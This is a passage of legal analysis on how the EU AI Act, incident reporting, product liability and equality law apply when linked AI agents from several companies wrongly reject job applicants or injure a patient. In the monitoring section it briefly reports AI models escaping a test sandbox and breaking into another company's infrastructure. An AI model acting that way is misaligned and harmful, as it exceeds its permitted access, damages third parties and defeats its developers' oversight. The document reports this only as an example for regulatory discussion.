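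The employer must follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it works. It must also tell A about risks and ensure that the data it supplies is relevant, as far as it controls that data. *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents*, from AAIF, the foundation that hosts A2A and MCP, notes that deployers generally have to keep logs under their control for at least six months. However, the employer may not have any logs from B's agent.

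Article 26 also requires employers to tell applicants when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Private employers normally don't have to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. Gardhouse and Oueslati consider this a gap, because hiring agents can reproduce biases over many automated steps.

Whether the employer separately deploys B's agent depends on what "under its authority" means. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, authority means taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used, and does not require technical control. In the Commission's example, a company that commissions an advertisement without deciding whether and how the agency uses AI is not a deployer.

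By analogy, an employer that picks B's agent from a menu to use on applications is a deployer of that agent. An employer that has never heard of B probably is not, though it is still the deployer of A's hiring system. In that case, A is more likely to be the deployer of B's agent as a separate product, because A decided that the assistant should use such agents. This matters when, for instance, B's instructions require human review, because the deployer is responsible for following them.

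Nugteren points out that even when the roles are clear, the employer has to monitor the system, but the Act gives it no framework for specifying before purchase how A's and B's agents should coordinate, what they should log or where they should stop. The employer also has no standard way to check these properties afterwards, and it cannot write useful requirements if A and B do not document how their agents behave with other agents. Nugteren therefore recommends procurement templates, which would help employers ask the right questions but would not oblige B to answer them.

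### Telling people that they are dealing with an agent

The duties in Article 50 already apply, whether or not a system is high-risk. If a system interacts directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Under the European Commission's guidelines, the duty covers agents that book appointments or manage correspondence, including those that work with other agents. If a provider cannot tell in advance whether its agent will interact with people, the agent must identify itself as AI wherever this is reasonably likely.

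C's agent should therefore tell candidates that it is an AI system when it writes to them about interview times. The Commission also expects an agent to disclose whom it is acting for, which here is the employer. That goes beyond the wording of Article 50(1), which only requires that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could take a narrower view.

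B's agent is probably outside this duty, because the duty covers only direct interaction and the recruiter does not exchange messages with B's agent. The Commission also excludes background calls between AI systems if their outputs are not intended to reach people, but that exclusion may not apply here because B's ranking reaches the recruiter through A's assistant. A must ensure that the recruiter knows the assistant is an AI system. T's connector is only a component, so it carries no Article 50 duty.

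Nugteren objected to the May draft of the guidelines because it did not deal with several agents shaping one output. The final version goes a little further. An agent should disclose that it is an AI system to the person instructing it at key steps, including when it relies on outputs from other AI systems, but the text does not clearly require it to name the other agents. A's assistant could therefore disclose that it is an AI system and still present B's ranking as its own. The employer's notice to the applicant under Article 26 must mention the high-risk system, but nothing in Article 50 requires anyone to tell the applicant that another company's agent produced the score.

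### Too many hands

Gardhouse and colleagues call this a "many-hands problem", in which several companies share control and knowledge of an agent, but none sees all the risks or is responsible for all of them. They trace the term to Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 work on computer systems. They acknowledge that the Act divides duties along the value chain, but think it relies too much on disclosures from one company to the next. Those disclosures may come too late or contain too little detail, and the companies that receive them may lack the technical means to monitor or override what an agent does.

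Toolmakers are the paper's main concern. Tools largely determine what an agent can do, but the companies that make them are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act reaches them mainly through contracts. Voluntary model contract terms are unlikely to secure the necessary cooperation, according to the paper.

*Ahead of the Curve*, an earlier report by Oueslati and Robin Staes-Polet for the think tank The Future Society (June 2025), allocated measures in a more orderly way among model providers, system providers and deployers. In *Governing AI Agents Under the EU AI Act*, a talk on the draft report, Staes-Polet (2025) used risk identification as an example. The model provider maps broad ways in which harm could arise, the system provider develops more specific scenarios, and the deployer's part is closer to filling in a form. Staes-Polet gives model providers a particular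 responsibility because they have the most resources and technical expertise.

This allocation suits M, A and the employer, where each company knows more than the one before it about the actual use. It suits A and B less well. M's expertise does not let it see what A's assistant sends to B's agent, and a form for the employer will not show how B calculates its scores. Schnurr's chain of contracts fills part of this gap by making B answer to A and B's suppliers answer to B, but only if A and B have a contract.

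The many-hands argument is therefore convincing for agents that first connect at run time, but weaker when A chooses its suppliers in advance. As the provider of the combined system, A is responsible for the whole product and can refuse to use an agent whose maker will not explain how it works. T's exemption is also less of a problem, because A can read and test an open-source connector. A closed search service that the assistant calls without a negotiated contract is a bigger problem. Article 25(4) seems to cover the service in principle, but A has neither the service's code nor a promise of help.

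Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body could pool the information that companies already collect under the Act. This would help authorities see patterns that no single company can observe. Pooling alone would not give A the information it needs about B's agent before release, so A would still depend on a contract with B or on its own tests.

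## Monitoring, incident reports and compensation when linked agents cause harm

Suppose A's specification requires its assistant to turn each CV into a list of jobs and dates before passing the application on. The list has no field for explaining employment gaps. B's agent lowers the score of anyone with an unexplained gap, as B's documentation describes, and the assistant drops everyone below the cut-off. Both agents work as specified, but the assistant rejects many qualified applicants, most of them women, whose CVs explained that they had taken parental leave.

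### Noticing the failure

Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on its performance throughout its lifetime. Where relevant, Article 72(2) extends this to "the interaction with other AI systems". B has this duty for its ranking agent and A has it for the combined hiring system, but their records would probably differ a great deal:

| Company | Records it probably has | What they would miss |
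|---|---|---|
| A | Original CVs, extracted lists, B's scores, the cut-off | How B's agent calculated the scores |
| B | Extracted lists and scores | The original CVs, the cut-off and the rejections |
| C | Details of applicants invited to interview | Everyone who was rejected |
| M | Requests to its model, if M keeps them | The final hiring decisions |
| T | None, if the connector runs on someone else's computers | The whole process |
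| Employer | Applications, shortlist and people hired | The extracted lists and scores, unless A displays them |

A could find this failure without knowing how B's agent works, but it would have to compare the CVs of a sample of rejected applicants with the lists it sent to B. B might find nothing wrong in its own logs, because the missing explanation never reached B.

Checking for discrimination is harder if nobody has recorded the relevant characteristic. Article 4a, which the European Union added in 2026, lets providers and deployers process sensitive data such as ethnicity where this is strictly necessary to detect bias. They must not let other parties receive or access the data. A and B could each test for bias this way, but they could not pool applicants' ethnic data under this article to test the combination.

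The Act does not specify what an analysis of interactions must contain. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans, three months before the high-risk rules for hiring apply.

A recent security incident suggests that the company running an agent may be the last to learn that the agent has caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped an internal test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to HSF Kramer's *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), OpenAI became aware of this only after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. A rejected applicant has less to investigate than Hugging Face did, usually only a rejection email.

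### Reporting it

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they occurred. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations intended to protect fundamental rights. Only the last of these is likely to cover the rejected applicants.

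The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, published in September 2025, is the most detailed official reading of the article. It counts a system as a cause if the harm would probably not have occurred without it, even if a person made the final decision. For example, a recruitment system might discard qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity, and the employer might then consider only those who passed. But the Commission would limit reports about fundamental rights to significant interference "on a large scale", which would exclude a single unfair rejection but probably include a pattern across A's customers.

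The parental leave case is somewhat less clear than the Commission's example, because the agents penalised employment gaps rather than gender. EU equality law also covers neutral criteria that put women at a particular disadvantage without good justification, so A would be unwise to rely on the difference. If the assistant had instead misread two-column CVs, the rejections would be equally wrong but probably not reportable.

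Neither agent malfunctioned, which also matters. The draft describes a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states. B could argue that its agent failed in neither way. A has a weaker argument, because its product is the combination, and the Commission counts misclassifications and unexpected system behaviour as incidents too. Even so, B may also have to report, because its scores were a necessary cause of the rejections. The draft does not explain how two providers should handle one incident.

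A would have 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, and could send an incomplete report first. The limit falls to two days if the incident is also a "widespread infringement", which can include the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three member states at once. A hiring product with customers across the EU could quite easily meet that definition.

If the employer discovers the problem, the Commission expects it to inform A within 24 hours, and then the distributor and the authorities. The employer takes over A's reporting duties if A does not answer within a further 24 hours. The draft does not similarly require A to warn B.

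This gap could also lead to the loss of evidence. A must investigate, but it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before informing the authorities. The Commission counts software updates to components involved in the incident as such alterations. B, unaware of the incident, might release a routine update and delete the old version. A's contract with B should therefore require B to preserve the relevant version and logs on request.

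If M's model poses systemic risk, Article 55 separately requires M to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and to national authorities where appropriate. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission has published a template for these reports and does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing. In the parental leave case, M probably has nothing to report unless A tells it that the model contributed to the failure.

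Even widely known model incidents may fall outside the reporting duty. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes a September 2026 report whose legal basis nobody had identified. The Code of Practice sets deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for several kinds of serious harm, but nobody had demonstrated measurable harm to the wiki. TNW also notes that Article 55 applies once a model is on the market, while OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face breach mainly to an unreleased research model. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (2026), Bastians and Herbosch consider the Hugging Face incident reportable but warn that future ones may not be.

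The Commission has since used its power to ask questions. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response.

### The unfinished guidance and its critics

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gives 7 November 2025 as the closing date for the consultation on the draft Article 73 guidance. In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The Commission's page still listed the guidance as a draft in late May 2026, and the Commission does not appear to have published a final version since.

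The Digital Omnibus made the guidance less urgent. It postponed the sections of the Act that define high-risk systems and set their main requirements, but not Articles 72 and 73, which have formally applied since August 2026. Those articles have little effect on hiring before 2 December 2027, because the rule that makes a hiring system high-risk does not apply until then. The exemption for systems already on the market by that date appears to cover monitoring and reporting too.

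*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft for assuming that an incident is a single event caused by one system. It calls on the Commission to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from interactions between systems, and that small effects can add up. Its examples include fuel prices in Germany that rose when pricing algorithms reacted to each other, and the 2010 "Flash Crash", in which automated trading systems sent share prices down within minutes. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, which specialises in such interactions.

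The criticism is fair, but better guidance would help less than the article suggests. The draft's causation test already allows an incident to have several causes, and in the hiring case A is responsible for the combination. The fuel example is harder because competing companies ran the algorithms and nobody provided the combined system. But fuel pricing is not a high-risk use under Annex III, so Article 73 would not apply however the Commission defined an incident. Covering fuel pricing would require an amendment to the Act. The article also says the guidelines are legally binding from August 2026, but Commission guidelines are not legally binding.

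Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft offers users, researchers and whistleblowers no structured way to report incidents, and they propose confidential reports from third parties. Article 85 lets anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to a market surveillance authority, but this is of limited use to an applicant who does not know that B's agent exists. Confidential reports would therefore be more useful to staff at A or B who notice a pattern.

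### Tracing the cause

Once someone notices a failure, an investigator has to work out which agent caused it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether language models could do this. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, which worked mostly on questions that required web research. An algorithm had generated 126 of the systems, and the other was Magentic-One, a more mature system designed by people.

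Three experts labelled the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They looked for the earliest "decisive" error, meaning one whose correction would have turned failure into success. This took them about 84 hours in total. They initially marked between 15% and 30% of their labels as uncertain and settled disagreements by discussion.

Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the error in the logs: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the error. Reading everything at once was best for naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% accuracy, compared with about 21% for random guessing. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for guessing. In the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had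 close to zero accuracy at finding the step. The reasoning models o1 and DeepSeek R1 did not do consistently better.

These models are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current ones can do. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) excludes single-agent failures from its tests because methods for tracing them have nearly reached the maximum score. Researchers evidently still consider failures involving several agents worth measuring, since the paper tests on 1,750 of them, part of a larger successor to Zhang's dataset.

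Even with better models, A will not be able to see inside B's agent, whereas the investigators in these experiments had logs from all the agents. The right answer may also still depend on a convention. In the parental leave case, A's assistant could have kept the explanation, or B's agent could have asked about the gap. Under Zhang's rule, A's assistant would be at fault because it acted first. That rule is sensible for labelling data, but it is a poor way to decide legal fault. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accepts that experts can reasonably disagree about which step caused a failure, and records their different views.

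### Which authority investigates

A national authority would normally investigate A's assistant, because A did not make the model it runs on. But if B had trained the general-purpose model its own agent runs on, the AI Office would supervise that agent. B would then report an incident to the AI Office, while A would report the same incident to a national authority.

The European Union's amendments also give the AI Office sole responsibility for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. But national authorities still supervise the employer unless it is the provider or belongs to the provider's corporate group. Regulators could therefore open separate inquiries into the employer, A, B and M over the same group of rejected applicants.

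A sends its report to the country where the incident happened. When the AI Office receives a report, it must forward the relevant information to the country where the provider or its representative is based. If the provider is in Ireland and the applicants are in Poland, the AI Office must inform the Irish authority and could presumably inform the Polish one as well.

The AI Office's new powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*. It can inspect premises, order companies to explain their systems and require them to keep data. It can impose fines, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. These powers would be very useful for working out what several agents did, but in this role the AI Office can use them only for systems it supervises.

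In other cases, the Act relies on cooperation between national authorities and the AI Office. A national authority that cannot get the information it needs about M's model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. If the authority suspects a provider that the AI Office supervises, it can ask the Office to act. It may then wait up to four months to learn whether the Office will, and B might have replaced its agent several times by then.

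The amendments give authorities more power over uncooperative suppliers. Breaching the duty to help a new provider (Article 25(2)) or to agree terms with the provider of a high-risk system (Article 25(4)) now carries a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but none of this money goes to the applicants.

### Compensation for an injured patient

The AI Act gives people harmed by an AI system no right to damages. For physical injury, the main EU law is the new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date. Claimants must prove that a product was defective and caused their damage, but they do not have to prove that a company was careless.

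Suppose a hospital's assistant summarises patient records and asks another company's agent to recommend a drug. The summary leaves out an allergy, and the patient is injured. The directive expressly treats software as a product, including software offered as an online service, and it applies whether or not the AI Act classifies the system as high-risk. The company that made the assistant is the manufacturer. When a court assesses whether the assistant was defective, it must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can expect to use with it.

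The company behind the drug agent may also be liable, as the manufacturer of a component. Under the directive, software connected to a product can be a component if the connection is within the product manufacturer's control. The company is liable only if the component itself is defective, and it has a defence if the fault lies in the design of the larger product. Here it could argue that its agent gave a correct answer to an incomplete summary. The patient could reply that a safe agent would have asked about allergies.

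If both companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost under national law and their contracts. Those contracts cannot reduce the patient's claim. The directive is less clear about agents that first connect at run time. According to its recitals, merely making a connection technically possible does not count as consent to it, but a manufacturer whose own software selects and calls the other agent has done more than make the connection possible.

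The patient also gets help with proof. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the company refuses. It can also presume a defect if the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, which could include the AI Act's requirements. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The patient therefore does not need to identify the exact step that failed. Identifying it matters more when the companies argue over who should bear the cost.

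Others in the chain face less liability. The directive excludes open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so T would usually not be liable, but a manufacturer that builds T's connector into its product is liable for defects the connector causes. A distributor is liable mainly when it fails to identify the manufacturer or another responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked.

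### Compensation for a rejected applicant

The applicant who took parental leave has probably suffered no damage that the directive covers. The directive compensates for death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for professional purposes. Under its recitals, discrimination and pure economic loss do not by themselves trigger liability. An applicant who became clinically depressed might have a claim, but would have to connect the illness to a defect in the software.

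Equality law offers a better route, usually against the employer. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none, and it cannot simply blame A's product. Those facts are hard to get because one applicant cannot see how the assistant treated everyone else. Article 86 of the AI Act helps a little by giving people the right to an explanation from the deployer of certain high-risk systems, but the employer may not know how B calculated the score. National equality bodies can also obtain documents through the market surveillance authority.

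Data protection law might apply to A or B. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. B's rankings are similar in that respect. Applicants can claim compensation for damage caused by unlawful processing of their data, but they must prove the damage. If the rejection was a mistake that involved no discrimination or breach of data protection law, they may have no claim.

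The proposed AI Liability Directive would have made some of these claims easier. The Commission published it in 2022 and gave discrimination in AI-assisted recruitment as an example of what it would cover. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault caused the AI system's output. The applicant would still have had to show fault, so the proposal would not have resolved cases where every agent worked as specified. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

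### Identifiers, shared logs and joint investigations

An identifier for each agent would help establish who was involved, though not why the applicants received low scores. A2A already gives each task an identifier and each agent a card, but an investigator would also need the exact version of B's agent and the legal name of its provider. If B's agent was found at run time, its identifier could be the only way to discover that B took part.

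Investigators could learn more if A and B both logged the task identifier, the data sent and the result. They could then compare the original CV with the extracted list and see that the explanation was missing. The companies could keep separate logs in a common format and release the matching entries after an incident, without revealing their source code. They would need to agree on how long to keep the logs, since a pattern in hiring may take longer to become visible than the Act's general minimum of six months.

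Pooled incident reports would be most useful for repeated failures. Zhang's three methods were often wrong about individual cases, but all correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. Similarly, if several reports involved different hiring assistants that all use B's agent, authorities would have a good reason to examine that agent. Somebody would first have to notice the failures, and the reports would have to name the agents that the assistants called.

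Article 74 already allows national authorities and the Commission to propose joint investigations into categories of high-risk systems that present a serious risk in at least two member states, with the AI Office coordinating. This could bring the inquiries into A, B and M together. But the article does not clearly cover a failure at one employer in one country, where the authorities would depend on the ordinary duties to cooperate.

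In the parental leave case, the easiest remedy is a test that A can run alone. Before release and regularly afterwards, A could send complete CVs through the whole chain, including pairs that differ only in whether they contain an explained career break. If the assistant rejects only one CV in each pair, A has found the problem without knowing anything about B's model.
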